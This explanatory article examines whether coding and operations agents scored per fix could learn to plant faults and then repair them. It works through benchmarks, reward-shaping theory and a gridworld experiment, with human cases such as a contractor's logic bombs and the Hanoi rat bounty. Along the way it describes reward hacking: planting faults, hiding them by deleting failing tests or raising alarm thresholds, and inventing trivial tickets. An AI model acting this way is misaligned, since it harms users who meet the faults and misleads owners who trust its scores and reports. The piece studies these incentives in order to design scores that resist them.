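# Can coding and maintenance agents scored on fixes learn to create the problems they fix?

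## What does it mean for an agent to create its own work?

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to edit, run and test software over many steps. An operations agent investigates alerts and changes running systems to restore service. The people who build and buy these agents often score them on repairs, such as bugs fixed, tests passed, tickets closed or alerts resolved. A fault here is any defect, failing test, misconfiguration or outage that someone could earn credit for repairing. Some of these scores are per-fix scores, which add credit for every repair and subtract nothing for new faults. An agent can raise a per-fix score by causing a fault and then repairing it. Self-created work is repair work on a fault that the agent itself caused, for whatever reason.

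Some scoring methods give agents an incentive to create problems they can then fix. Agents also create many such problems by accident, but no documented case has surfaced of a deployed agent breaking something to get credit for fixing it. These are separate claims, and evidence for one does little to support the others. The incentive follows from the scoring arithmetic alone, while accidental problems have to be measured. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents three maintenance tasks in a row on the same code. When an agent began a later task on its own earlier work, that work already failed tests from the earlier tasks two times out of three. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found that agents usually solved fewer follow-on tasks when they built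 on agent-written code than on human code, with a gap of up to 13.1 percentage points. Neither experiment rewarded agents for leaving faults behind, so neither result is evidence about motive.

### From a bug report to a score

*SWE-sweep* (Lieret, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a real bug in matplotlib, a Python plotting library. A function that formats axis labels accepts either a true/false switch or a number, which sets a fixed offset for the labels. A user who asks for an offset of 1 does not get it, because Python treats 1 as equal to True and the code mistakes it for the switch.

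The agent usually receives the text of the bug report and a copy of the code. SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 such tasks from 12 Python projects, has worked this way since 2023. The model writes a command, a surrounding program runs it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. The model might search for the formatter, read it, write a short script that reproduces the failure, change the faulty line, run the project's tests and submit a patch, which is a list of changed lines.

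Tests then decide the grade. A fail-to-pass test must fail on the old code and pass after the change: for this bug, one could set the offset to 1 and check that the formatter keeps it. A pass-to-pass test passes already and must keep passing; one could check that True still works as a switch. Pan and colleagues write the two conditions in symbols. If S is the code before a correct patch and S′ the code after it, then

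F2P(S) = fail, F2P(S′) = pass

P2P(S) = P2P(S′) = pass

Developers who train agents on such tasks commonly use an all-or-nothing reward. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the standard recipe and writes the reward as a product, R = o₁ × o₂ × … × oₘ, where each o is 1 if the corresponding test passes on the final code and 0 if it fails, so one failure makes the reward zero. *SWE-World* (2026), which uses a language model to simulate the test run, states the same rule, with a reward of 1 if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes and 0 otherwise.

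This rule is stricter than a per-fix score, since an agent that breaks a tested behaviour gets no credit at all. But it doesn't penalise damage that no test covers, or damage that the agent undoes before it submits. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) classed 10.7% of passing runs as lucky passes, a category that includes regression cycles (the agent breaks something that worked, then has to get it working again), blind retries and missing checks. A regression cycle doesn't raise the score when one final grade covers the whole run, but it could if the broken code became the next rewarded task. A net score, based on the change in the number of open faults, would prevent this, provided someone can count the faults.

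### From an alert to a repair

Operations agents work in site reliability engineering (SRE), the practice of keeping software services running and meeting measured targets for availability and recovery. Suppose a new release makes a shop's payment service time out. Alerts arrive from the payment service, the checkout page and the front end within about a minute. The agent has to recognise these as one incident, read logs and recent changes to find the cause, act on it, and check that customers can pay again.

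*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on this sequence. It runs a live demonstration application, injects about sixty overlapping faults in an hour, and wakes the agent every two minutes with the alerts so far. The agent can restart or scale a service, roll back a release, change the configuration, or write and deploy a patch. For each fault, the agent gets a third of a point for grouping the alerts correctly, another third if it then names the responsible service and component, and the last third if its own action then restores health before the benchmark removes the fault. Attempting a forbidden operation halves the total. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, and completed repairs were rare.

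Commercial products follow much the same steps with a person involved. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells an Ops Agent that looks for the root cause when an alert or support ticket comes in. It then proposes an exact operation and the steps to reverse it. AWS says that no operation runs until the customer approves it, and that the agent then confirms the issue is gone. AWS advertises that this cuts the mean time to resolution from hours to minutes.

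### Three routes from a score to behaviour

A score can shape an agent through training, through the agent's instructions, or through the decisions of the company that buys it.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, and the training algorithm makes the steps of high-scoring attempts more likely. The model need not know what the score is. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, observed that designers apply the performance measure from outside and that an agent can often do well without explicit knowledge of it. To learn fault-planting this way, a model would first have to break and repair something by chance within the work that one score covers, and that attempt would have to score higher than attempts that left sound code alone. It cannot score higher under all-or-nothing grading of a single bug, because an honest repair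 already earns the maximum. Training on long runs of tasks with separate credit for each repair would give planted faults more opportunity to raise the score.

Instructions work faster than training because a model can act on them without being trained on the particular score. Lieret and colleagues, for example, warn the agent in their prompt that breaking any test that passed at the start will set its score to zero, and they tell it to run the test suite first and remember what already fails. A model can also reason about what such a warning doesn't cover. Instructions are probably the easiest route to study by experiment, since a researcher can add or delete them at will.

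A purchasing metric can select among agents without changing any of them, because customers renew the product that closes more tickets and the vendor keeps the version that sells. Datadog's *Pricing* page offers automated investigations of alerts through prepaid AI credits and promotes them as reducing time to resolution. *AI agents are changing how businesses pay for software* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that Atlassian, which makes the ticket tracker Jira, has begun to meter some customer requests that an AI agent resolves without passing them to a human. According to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*, OpenAI lets some major customers pay only when its AI completes a task, such as a customer support interaction. A support agent has few ways to cause the next complaint, but a coding agent with write access to the product has more. The same contract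 for bug fixes would therefore reward the vendor for each fix, including fixes to faults the agent introduced, unless it also deducted money for new faults.

One route can lead to another. For example, a vendor paid for each resolved ticket has a reason to train its agent on resolved tickets too, or to mention them in the prompt.

### Planted, accidental, concealed, invented

A planted fault is one that an agent causes because it expects credit for repairing it. For example, an agent tidying code near the working matplotlib formatter could change the check so that 1 once again counts as True. If a user complains and the report enters the agent's queue, the agent can close it within minutes because it knows which line to restore.

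An agent creates an accidental fault through poor or incomplete work, without intending to repair it later. For example, it might fix the formatter by accepting only Python's own True and False as the switch. That handles the number 1 correctly. But NumPy, the numerical library that matplotlib relies on, has its own versions of true and false. The old check recognised them, while the new one would treat them as numbers. If no test covers them, the patch passes and someone finds the fault weeks later. Pan and colleagues describe a real case in a small library that parses lists of code changes. On the first task, the agent split the input into lines in a way that failed the hidden tests. On the second, it reused that faulty logic and failed again, though it solved the second task when it started from the developers' code. Agents also undo their own working repairs. In 42 of the runs that Lieret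 and colleagues analysed, at least one was lost after a later edit.

A planted fault and an accidental one can be the same line of code, so reading the code may not show which it is. Attribution, which traces a fault to the change and the agent or person that introduced it, doesn't show why it was introduced. A planted fault depends on the credit for fixing it, so if the designers stop rewarding repairs, planted faults should become rarer while accidental ones continue as before. The same test applies to an agent that learned the habit in training and never writes down a plan. Such an agent may "expect" credit only in the sense that the behaviour persists because credit used to follow it. Bugs that an agent inserts on request fall outside the definition. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes a training method in which one agent earns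 reward for inserting bugs that are hard but possible to solve, and a second agent tries to solve them. Inserting bugs is the first agent's assigned job, and it gets no separate credit for repairing them.

Concealment means leaving a fault in place but keeping the measure from detecting it. For example, a coding agent might leave a formatter broken and delete the test that fails because of it. An operations agent can do the same by raising an alarm's threshold until the alarm stops.

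Invented work consists of trivial or non-existent problems that an agent reports or adds so that closing them raises a count, such as ten tickets about missing full stops in the formatter's comments, all opened and closed in one afternoon. It can be hard to distinguish from real work. *PROBE* (2026), a study in which agents audited whole codebases, found that the best configuration recovered only 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers went on to fix, and that at most 8.1% of any configuration's reports matched those bugs. Yet the bugs the agents reported were generally real, so a report that no maintainer would bother with is weak evidence of invention. Similarly, Lieret and colleagues decided against penalising extra fixes because they could not reliably tell needless work from repairs to unrecorded bugs.

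Planting, concealment and invented work are all forms of reward hacking, which means scoring well in ways the score's designer did not intend. An accidental fault is not reward hacking, even when the agent later scores points for fixing it.

### Where the idea comes from

The worry predates language models. In a footnote to their 1995 chapter, Russell and Norvig warn that if a vacuuming agent is scored on how much dirt it picks up, some clever agent will bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. They would rather measure how clean the floor is, though they concede that this is harder than weighing dirt. A later edition of *Intelligent Agents* moves the example into the main text and has the agent clean up the dirt, dump it back on the floor and clean it up again. It suggests awarding a point for each clean square at each moment, perhaps with a penalty for electricity and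 noise.

Whether an agent can gain by creating its own work depends on small details of how it is scored. *The Vacuum World*, a program in the University of Washington's course files, describes its score as 100 points for each piece of dirt vacuumed up, minus a point per step and minus 1,000 if the agent fails to return home. The code counts the pieces of dirt inside the agent when it computes the score, although the description sounds like it rewards every pickup. An agent that emptied its bag and refilled it would therefore gain nothing and lose a point for each extra step.

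Twenty-one years after that footnote, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used the example of a fictional office robot. If the robot is rewarded for cleaning messes, it "may intentionally create work so ..." If it is rewarded for not seeing any messes, it might close its eyes, which is concealment in the sense above. The job is the same, but the way it goes wrong depends on the score. Poole and Mackworth repeat the point in the *Social Impact* section of their textbook, with a cleaning robot that might get most of its reward from messes it creates, and a delivery robot that hides so that nobody can give it new tasks.

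All of these are thought experiments. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the nearest early case with a trained agent, which comes from a boat-racing game. The designers wanted the agent to finish the race quickly and gave it extra reward for hitting green blocks along the course. It learned to go round in circles, hitting the same blocks over and over. The agent exploited a reward it could collect repeatedly, but the game supplied the blocks, so the agent didn't have to create its own work.

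## When does a score for fixes make it pay to break things?

Suppose an agent maintains a web shop and can take ten actions a week. Repairing a fault takes one action, and so does causing one. Two faults arise each week on their own, and the shop's owner gives one point for every repair. An honest agent repairs only those two faults, so it earns 2 points and leaves eight actions unused. A second agent also repairs them, then uses its other eight actions to cause four more faults and repair those, earning 6 points. The shop works at the end of the week in either case, but the second agent's customers have run into four extra faults.

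If A faults arrive and the agent has N actions, planting adds (N − A)/2 points, or half the spare actions. An agent with a full queue gains nothing from planting, because every breakage uses up an action that could have earned a point on a real repair. But a full queue is poor protection when real faults are hard to repair. Suppose a real fault takes five actions to diagnose and repair, while a planted one still takes two, since the agent knows which line it changed. In ten actions, the agent can repair two real faults or plant and repair five, so it scores more by ignoring the real ones. Planting scores more than real work whenever causing and repairing a fault takes fewer actions than repairing a real one.

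### Loops that pay

Breaking something and then repairing it returns the shop to its starting state. Under the per-fix score, the agent earns 0 for the breakage and 1 for the repair, and can then repeat the cycle. Under any score, if a sequence of steps returns to its starting state with a positive total, an agent can keep repeating it until it runs out of actions.

A designer can prevent this by making the total score for every loop zero or less. A total below zero discourages useful work, though, because an agent sometimes has to break things temporarily to improve them, for instance when it swaps an old component for a new one. A total of exactly zero removes the reward for breaking things without penalizing this work.

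Reinforcement learning researchers found in the 1990s that agents could gain reward by going in loops. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes their account and simplifies the problem to four positions in a row. The agent loses 1 point for each step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction, a step forward earns 2 points overall and a step back loses 1. Each round trip then earns 1 point, so with enough round trips the agent can score more than it would by reaching the goal.

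A soccer example is closer to planting. According to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), a robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate. The robot had to lose contact with the ball before it could touch it again, so, unlike the boat-racing agent, it undid its own achievement to repeat it. But *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes the soccer behaviour only as something an agent might learn, so the bicycle example is stronger evidence.

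Rewards for intermediate steps still cause trouble when models are trained to fix bugs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes runs in which a language model solved so few bugs that whole groups of attempts scored zero, which left the training algorithm nothing to learn from. Small rewards for editing a file, running the tests or producing a diff kept the training going, but the model responded with more edits, test runs and diffs, none of which fixed anything. Nothing in the account suggests that the model broke code on purpose.

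### Rewards that cancel

If every loop totals zero, the agent must earn the same total on every route between two states. Otherwise, returning to the start by the same path would complete two loops with different totals. The designer can therefore give each state a number, called its potential and written Φ, and score each move by the change in Φ.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out the consequences in a 1999 paper, the one on which Klassen based his slides. Let s be the state before an action and s′ the state after it. Their extra reward for the action is

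F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward loses value for each step that the agent has to wait. For the web shop, let Φ be minus the number of open faults. An agent that breaks something in a working shop moves from Φ = 0 to Φ = −1 and receives γ(−1) − 0 = −γ. The repair moves it back and pays γ(0) − (−1) = 1. That payment comes one step later, so it is worth γ, and the loop totals −γ + γ = 0. If n faults are already open, the same detour totals n(1 − γ²), which is exactly what the agent would receive for doing nothing for two steps. Planting has no advantage there either.

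The terms cancel over longer stretches too. Over T steps the discounted rewards add up to

γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(starting state)

and everything in between drops out. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding F to a task's original reward never changes which policies are best, a policy being a rule for choosing actions. Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes their conditions as both necessary and sufficient. Designers add F because it speeds up learning: the agent gets feedback on every step instead of waiting for a distant result.

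The theorem holds for bad rewards as well as good ones. If the original reward gives one point per repair, planting faults is the best policy with or without F. F can't replace the original reward either. In a task that never ends, the first term of the sum shrinks to zero, so F alone gives the agent a total of −Φ(starting state) whatever it does, and the agent has no reason to repair anything. The designer still needs an original reward that expresses what the owner wants. One candidate is a penalty of one point for every open fault at every step, the software equivalent of Russell and Norvig's reward for a clean floor. The agent then loses at least one point for each fault it plants, and F does not offset the loss.

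If the score covers one week without discounting, the sum simplifies to the number of faults open at the start minus the number open at the end, which is a net score. If the owner counts on Monday after the two faults have arrived, the honest agent scores 2 − 0 = 2. The planting agent also scores 2 but takes eight more actions, so it gains nothing by planting faults. Even a tiny penalty per action would make planting score lower than honest work.

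### What has to hold for planting to pay

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, give a general test for such incentives. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event, meaning that the event is a means to reward, if it can cause the event and the event raises the reward it observes. For a planted fault under a per-fix score, four conditions must hold: the agent can influence how faults arise, the same agent gets the credit for repairing them, the score covers both the breakage and the repair, and nobody traces the fault to its cause.

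An agent that has no influence over faults earns only 2 points a week, because it has nothing left to fix with its eight spare actions. But this influence is harder to remove than it looks. Even if the owner stops the agent from touching anything that works, the agent can still choose how well to repair what doesn't. If a program leaks memory, restarting it clears the symptom until the memory fills up again, and each restart counts as a repair. An agent whose repairs all fail straight away could earn 10 points a week from two faults without deliberately breaking anything.

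The agent that planted the faults earns 2 again if another company's agent repairs them and gets the credit. The incentive to plant faults therefore depends on who gets the credit for repairing them. A vendor that sells both a coding agent and an operations agent benefits when one repairs what the other breaks. The same is true of two copies of a model that share a reward in training.

The period a score covers matters most in training. When a benchmark starts every task on a fresh copy of the code, the agent can't break something in one task and earn points for fixing it in a later one. A deployed agent that knows how its owner scores it could still break something now to earn points for fixing it later.

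If the owner traces every self-created repair and cancels the credit for it, the planting agent's score falls from 6 points back to 2, and planting gains it nothing. If tracing catches only half of these repairs, the agent keeps 4 points, still more than the honest agent. Without an added penalty, cancelling credit works only if tracing never misses, because the agent loses nothing by using its spare actions to plant problems.

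Everitt and colleagues represent such situations as diagrams of cause and effect, and they warn that these diagrams can rule out an instrumental goal but never prove that an agent has one. The four conditions have the same limit. If any one of them is missing, the agent has no incentive to plant a fault, but even when all four hold, it may still never plant one.

### How an agent can beat a net score

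A net score removes the profit from breaking and repairing during the week. It leaves other ways to gain, as the web shop shows when the owner counts open faults on Monday morning and again on Friday evening:

| What the agent does | Per-fix score | Net score | What customers meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the two faults | 2 | 2 | Two faults |
| Repairs them, then breaks and repairs four more things | 6 | 2 | Six faults |
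| Hides the two faults from the monitoring | 2 | 2 | Two faults that never go away |
| Breaks four things before Monday's count, then repairs all six | 6 | 6 | Six faults |

The owner can count only the faults that somebody can see, so the potential measures visible faults, and hiding a fault raises the score as much as repairing it. The loop argument doesn't rule this out, because the shop only appears to return to its starting state. When hiding takes one action and a proper repair takes five, hiding gives the higher net score. The net score also discourages an agent from looking for bugs that nobody has noticed, because each one it reports raises the count.

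An agent can also raise a net score by planting faults before the baseline count and repairing them afterward, because the score rises with the number of faults open at the start. An agent with access to the shop over the weekend could do this before Monday's count. The owner could prevent it by using Friday's closing count as Monday's opening count. The agent would then lose a point for each fault it planted over the weekend, and repairing the fault would only earn that point back. This doesn't work at handovers, such as the first day of a contract, when there is no earlier count to carry forward.

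Carrying the count forward also penalizes the agent for other people's mistakes. If colleagues introduced this week's two faults over the weekend, the honest agent loses 2 points, regains them by repairing the faults and finishes at zero. As long as the agent can't affect how many faults colleagues introduce, this lowers every strategy's score equally, so the same strategy still scores highest. But it makes comparisons between agents misleading. An agent that makes seven repairs on a busy project can score less than one that makes a single repair on a quiet project, and a buyer who looks only at the scores would pick the wrong one. If the agent can affect its colleagues' work, it gains by blocking or delaying their releases, since fewer changes bring fewer faults.

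If the owner starts a fresh count of faults each Monday, the agent can raise its score by planting faults over the weekend and fixing them during the week. A running count removes this incentive, but the agent then loses points for faults its colleagues cause. The owner can avoid both problems only by finding out who caused each fault.

### A cleaning agent that learned to hide dirt

Hiding is the only one of these exploits that a trained agent has shown in a small controlled setting. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a floor of 25 cells with four patches of dirt and a disposal bin. The agent can move in four directions, vacuum, or cover the dirt beneath it with a rug. It carries one piece of dirt at a time and empties it into the bin. The proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants,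 is a cheap sensor's count of the cells that look clean, including covered ones. The true reward is one point for each piece of dirt that reaches the bin.

Osei trained a small neural network on changes in the sensor's count, plus a potential-based reward for approaching the dirt and the bin. This reward is in effect a net score on visible dirt. After 500 practice runs of 40 steps each, the agent covered two patches of dirt and delivered none. Its final proxy reward was 23 out of a possible 24, and its true reward was 0.

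A second agent lost 2 points each time it covered dirt and 2 points if it finished a run still carrying dirt. It also learned from recorded demonstrations of honest cleaning. It reached the same proxy reward of 23 without covering any dirt, and delivered two of the four pieces.

The penalty targets exactly the difference between the two rewards. Dirt can disappear from the sensor's view in only three ways: the agent delivers it, covers it, or picks it up and never delivers it. If "cost" counts the dirt that the agent covers or fails to deliver, then over a whole run

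proxy = true + cost

where "proxy" means the rise in the sensor's count and not the final reading of 23. For the first agent Osei reports 2 = 0 + 2, and for the second 3 = 2 + 1. The reported figures don't quite fit together. The floor starts with 20 clean-looking cells, so a rise of 2 should end at 22. And a cost of 1 means that the second agent did leave one piece undelivered, although the paper describes its behaviour as free of abandonment. The central result doesn't depend on either figure, because the agent that learned from the sensor alone delivered nothing.

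This agent could hide dirt but had no action that put dirt on the floor, so the experiment is evidence about concealment, not about whether an agent would learn to plant dirt. The true reward is also a per-fix score, since it is given for every delivery, and it is safe only because the agent can't put dirt on the floor. If the agent could tip dirt back out of the bin, it could deliver the same piece repeatedly. The identity would also fail, because one piece delivered twice would give a proxy total of 1 and a true total of 2.

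### Can a simpler score ever be safe?

Owners use proxies because the thing they care about is hard to measure, and Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when that is safe. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ is a policy's expected total under the proxy and J₂ its expected total under the true reward. In other words, the agent can switch to a policy that the proxy ranks higher and the true reward ranks lower. The web shop meets this definition. If the true reward is minus the number of faults that customers meet, then moving from honest repair to planting raises the proxy from 2 to 6 and lowers the true reward from −2 to −6.

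A score can leave out something the owner cares about and still not be hackable. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about three rooms. If the robot earns one point each for cleaning the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, a worse result never scores higher than a better one. But if it earns a point only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both other rooms, even though the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one.

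Such safe simplifications disappear once the agent may choose at random. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all policies that pick actions with some probability, a pair of rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is the same for every policy or the two rank all policies identically. Suppose the proxy and the true reward have the same best and worst behaviours, but the proxy places a third behaviour 40% of the way up from worst to best and the true reward places it 60% of the way up. An agent that follows the best behaviour half the time and the worst the other half sits at 50% on both, so the proxy ranks this mixture above the third behaviour and the true reward ranks it below. Any difference in how widely the two rewards space behaviours can therefore change how they rank policies. Adding a potential-based reward meets the condition because it shifts every policy's total by the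 same amount, which keeps the ranking unchanged.

If the agent has only a finite set of policies to choose from, useful unhackable proxies always exist. This supports limiting what agents can do instead of trying to perfect the score. Suppose the agent in the web shop could repair none, one or both of the arriving faults, but could not break or hide anything. The per-fix score would then rank its options in the same order as the customers would.

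The theorem counts a pair as hackable even if no training process would ever find the offending policy, and Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. They cite experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in which optimising deliberately flawed proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings. Whether hacking occurs probably depends a good deal on how hard the exploit is to find. Osei notes that random exploration easily finds covering, which takes one action, while honest delivery takes a chain of them. Planting takes a breakage that earns nothing, followed by a repair, so an agent that learns by trial and error should find it less readily than hiding, but a language model that can read how its owner scores it doesn't have to find planting by accident.

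A small reward for repairs may do serious harm even if most of the score depends on working software. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) analyse a similar mistake using an example with three states: a waiting state worth 0, an intermediate step worth −1, and a goal worth a large amount M. Reaching the goal sends the agent back to the waiting state, where each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. The designer mistakenly gives the intermediate step a reward of M/20. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that keeps going for the goal then averages about 1 point per step, while one that stays at the intermediate step collects 5 per step. Under the true reward, the agent that stays loses 1 point per step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of means and ends has this effect if the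 goal is valuable enough and rare enough.

Their theorem covers only that example, and software differs from it in an important way because a working shop can keep working, so the owner can reward that state continuously. The closer parallel is a job that ends when it succeeds. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that earns reward for each small step towards recovery and so never cures the patient, because a cure would end the rewards. They also describe a trained agent in the video game Montezuma's Revenge that climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung indefinitely, because its learned reward function rewarded it for being there.

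Small repair bonuses can fail in the web shop too, because the agent decides how long a planted fault lasts. If the owner deducts 1 point for every hour that a fault stays open and adds 0.1 for each repair, the agent loses 0.9 points by planting a fault and repairing it after an hour, but gains 0.05 by repairing it after three minutes. The bonus therefore rewards frequent, very short outages. The owner could remove the gain from planting by refusing the bonus for any fault that lasts less than six minutes, but an agent that could repair a real fault in two minutes would then score higher by waiting another four.

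## Have people paid for repairs created the faults they repaired?

David Tinley, a contract programmer in Pennsylvania, did roughly what the planting agent does in the web shop. For about ten years he supplied software to a Siemens office near Pittsburgh, including automated spreadsheets for managing orders for electrical equipment. From about 2014 until May 2016 he planted logic bombs, hidden instructions that made his programs malfunction after a certain date. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Siemens Contract Employee Gets Jail Time for Intentionally Damaging Computers* (2019), Siemens did not know the cause and needed Tinley to fix the malfunctions. SecurityWeek reports that the company paid him to do so. The Next Web's *Siemens contractor pleads guilty to planting 'logic bomb' in spreadsheet software* (2019) explains that he fixed them by postponing the date, which meant the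 programs would fail again when the new date passed.

Siemens found out by chance in May 2016, when the software failed while Tinley was out of town and he had to give the company's IT staff the password so they could repair it. Siemens then spent about $42,000 on an investigation. Tinley pleaded guilty in July 2019 to intentional damage to a protected computer, a crime that carries up to ten years in prison. In December a judge sentenced him to six months in prison and two years of supervised release, and fined him $7,500.

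The plea establishes that Tinley planted the bombs, but not why. His lawyers said that he wanted to protect his proprietary program, not to make extra money, and the prosecutors' announcement of the sentence gives no motive. Without proof that he expected to gain from the repairs, this is probably, but not certainly, a case of planting faults to profit from fixing them. Postponing the date fits either motive, because it kept Siemens dependent on him. All four conditions for planting to pay were in place: Tinley wrote the code, he got the repair work, he stayed for years, and the password stopped anyone else from tracing the crashes. Schemes like his come to light only when they fail, so one conviction doesn't show how common they are.

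### Computers that arrived broken

Researchers can prepare a fault themselves to measure cheating that victims don't notice. Economists call a repair a credence good, because the buyer can't tell what she needs and may not know what she got. Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, describe three ways a mechanic can cheat: replacing more parts than necessary, doing too little to get the car running, and charging for work he didn't do.

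They and a colleague tested computer repair shops in Austria. They bought identical refurbished computers and damaged one of the two memory modules in each. The computers would not start and showed an unambiguous error message, so any competent technician could have diagnosed the fault with certainty. Undercover customers took them to 61 shops, about a quarter of those in the country. At some shops, chosen at random, the customer said he needed a bill. At the others, he said he needed it for an insurance claim.

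The average price was €70 without insurance and €129 with it. The university's IT department inspected the computers afterward and compared them with the bills. About a third of the difference came from unneeded repairs, which occurred only when the customer mentioned insurance. The other two thirds, around €40, came from extra working time. Shops charged insured customers for about 30 minutes more, although replacing a memory module takes 10 to 15.

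Overcharging to repair a fault is less serious than causing one. The researchers had broken these computers themselves, so the shops could profit without damaging anything. The experiment also gave the shops little reason to plant a fault, because padding the bill pays immediately, while a first-time customer may take the next broken computer elsewhere.

Padding works only while the buyer can't check the work. If the web shop's owner pays only for repairs that a fail-to-pass test confirms, the agent can't invent repairs so easily. But it can still plant faults, because a planted fault is real, like the crashes in Tinley's spreadsheets, and makes the test fail. Stricter checks that repairs are genuine may therefore make planting more attractive relative to other ways of cheating, unless someone also checks where the fault came from.

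Kerschbamer and Sutter also describe an experiment by Lu that isolates the role of credit in doctors' prescribing. Lu randomly varied whether doctors were told that a patient had insurance and whether they were told that the patient would buy the drugs from them or elsewhere. Doctors who expected a share of the drug sales wrote prescriptions that cost 43% more for insured patients than for uninsured ones. Doctors who expected no share had the same opportunity to overprescribe but treated insured and uninsured patients alike.

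### Bounties on rats and cobras

A bounty rewards people for each pest killed, much as a per-fix score rewards an agent for each repair, and in one well-documented case people responded by producing more pests. In 1902 the French authorities in Hanoi feared that rats would bring plague to the city, so they offered a small payment for each one killed. The historian Michael Vann learned of the episode from a file in a colonial archive, which held about a hundred forms listing daily kills. He told Ivan Franceschini in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt* that the totals rose from a few hundred a day in April to more than 20,000 on the peak day, then fell to zero by July.

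Vann could not explain the numbers from the forms alone, so he spent years reconstructing the story from other archives, memoirs and medical records. He told Marc Jason Gilbert in *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (2018) that officials did not want thousands of dead rats at city hall, so they accepted tails as proof. After about three months, officials found live rats without tails outside the city, and then rat farms in suburban villages. They also uncovered a trade that brought rats to Hanoi from all over northern Vietnam.

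People had found three ways to collect the bounty. Farming created new rats, which is like planting a fault. Cutting off a tail and releasing the rat satisfied the measure but left the problem in place, as concealment does, and the rat could go on to breed. Smuggling moved existing rats from places without a bounty to a place with one, without creating or hiding any. A coding agent could similarly copy a known bug from a project where repairs aren't rewarded into one where they are. Vann's evidence is enough to show that all three happened, but the daily counts don't show how many of the tails came from farms.

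A more famous story about cobras is probably false. In it, the British rulers of Delhi pay for dead cobras, people breed cobras to collect the bounty, and the breeders release their snakes when the government cancels it. The economist Horst Siebert named the "cobra effect" after this story in a 2001 book. *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze* (Le Breton, 2024) found little evidence that it happened, and The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019) reached the same conclusion.

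India did have snake bounties. The British Library's *Destruction of Venomous Snakes in India* (2012) describes a trial at Bangalore in 1873, where Dr Edward Nicholson paid 8 annas for each cobra. Villagers brought him bags of up to 20, but they brought far fewer cobras when he cut the rate to 3 annas. Nicholson predicted that a high enough reward would lead people to fetch cobras from distant places and keep them "alive until required for the market." He did not report that anyone had bred them.

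The rumour of breeding was nevertheless circulating by the same year. The Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson* traces it through newspapers and government records. In 1877 the government of Bombay argued against higher rewards because they would encourage breeding, but it cited no case. Ten years later it asked the Bombay Natural History Society about breeding, and the society's secretary called breeding in confinement "highly improbable." He suspected that the rumour came from people who found snake eggs and kept them until they hatched, to see whether the young were venomous and would earn the reward. The Friends of Snakes Society found no record of a breeding operation or a prosecution. It is a conservation group and may be biased in favour of snakes, but it names its archival sources, and its finding agrees with the other accounts.

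The society also relies on Sir Joseph Fayrer, a senior medical official who wrote in 1891 that breeding venomous snakes would never pay because they take so long to grow. It considers him credible because he supported bounties, but that seems a reason for caution, since it gave him a motive to dismiss an objection to them. His argument about cost is still sound, and it may explain why people farmed rats in Hanoi but apparently not cobras in India. One newspaper pointed out in 1873 that the countryside around Madras had a seemingly endless supply of wild snakes. Rats breed quickly, and the alternative to farming them was to hunt them in sewers, a job so unpleasant that Hanoi's sewer workers went on strike.

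### Paying for one task out of two

Most people paid by the repair will never hide a logic bomb, but the pay can still change their work. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) offers an explanation for why employers often pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output. It argues that most jobs combine several tasks, some of them hard to measure, and that if the employer pays more for a measured task, employees shift time and attention to it from the others.

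Suppose an employee at the web shop divides her time between repairing faults, which the owner can count, and taking care, which he can't. Care includes testing changes and cleaning up fragile code. On a fixed wage she does some of each, because people don't mind working up to a point. If the owner adds a bonus for repair work, she does more of it and takes less care. Leaving aside the employee's dislike of uncertain pay, the best bonus in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model is

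α = B₁ − kB₂

where B₁ is the value to the owner of an extra hour of repair, B₂ is the value of an extra hour of care, and k is the amount of care she gives up for each extra hour of repair. If an hour of repair is worth $100, an hour of care is worth $150 and k is one half, the best bonus is $25 an hour. If an hour of care is worth more than $200, the formula gives a negative number, and the owner does better with a fixed wage than with any bonus for repairs.

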